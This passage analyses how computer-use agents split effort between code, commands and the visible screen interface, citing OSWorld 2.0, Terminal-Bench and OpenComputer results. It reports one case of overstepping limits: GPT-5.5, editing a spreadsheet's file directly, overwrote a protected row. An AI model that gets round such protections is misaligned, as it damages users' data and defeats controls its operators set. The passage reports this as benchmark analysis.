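There is good evidence that agents avoid the visible interface. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on programmatic work and 37% on the screen. Across both models' runs, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. *StateAct*, the system that let Opus 4.8 read information directly from programs, called its screen-operating agent on only 28 of the 108 workflows.

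The ranking of some newer models also fits this explanation. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 42.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 34.1%. Opus 5 also outscored both on OSWorld 2.0, although Anthropic considers it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Its strength at command-line work might explain its higher OSWorld 2.0 score.

But GPT-5.5's results suggest that coding was not most of what mattered. It relied on code more than any other model that XLANG Lab analysed and led Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, yet both Opus models finished more workflows. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one approval. StateAct also did worse without its screen-operating agent, so those 28 workflows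 mattered.

Wei and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 343 OpenComputer tasks, about a third of the benchmark, that an agent can do either through the interface or with commands and scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly as many with commands and scripts (67.2%) as through the interface (73.0%), a difference of 1.7 standard errors. It was also much faster with commands, taking 141 seconds per task instead of 622. Commands would presumably do much worse on the rest of the benchmark, because Wei and colleagues had excluded the programs that don't work well from a command line.

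A model can also score highly on short tasks without a separate tool for running code. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified for a specialised model that received only screenshots and used only a mouse and keyboard. The model could still have opened a terminal on the screen and typed commands, as many agents do. Researchers could measure how much terminal access affects scores on long tasks by running the same models on OSWorld 2.0 with and without it.
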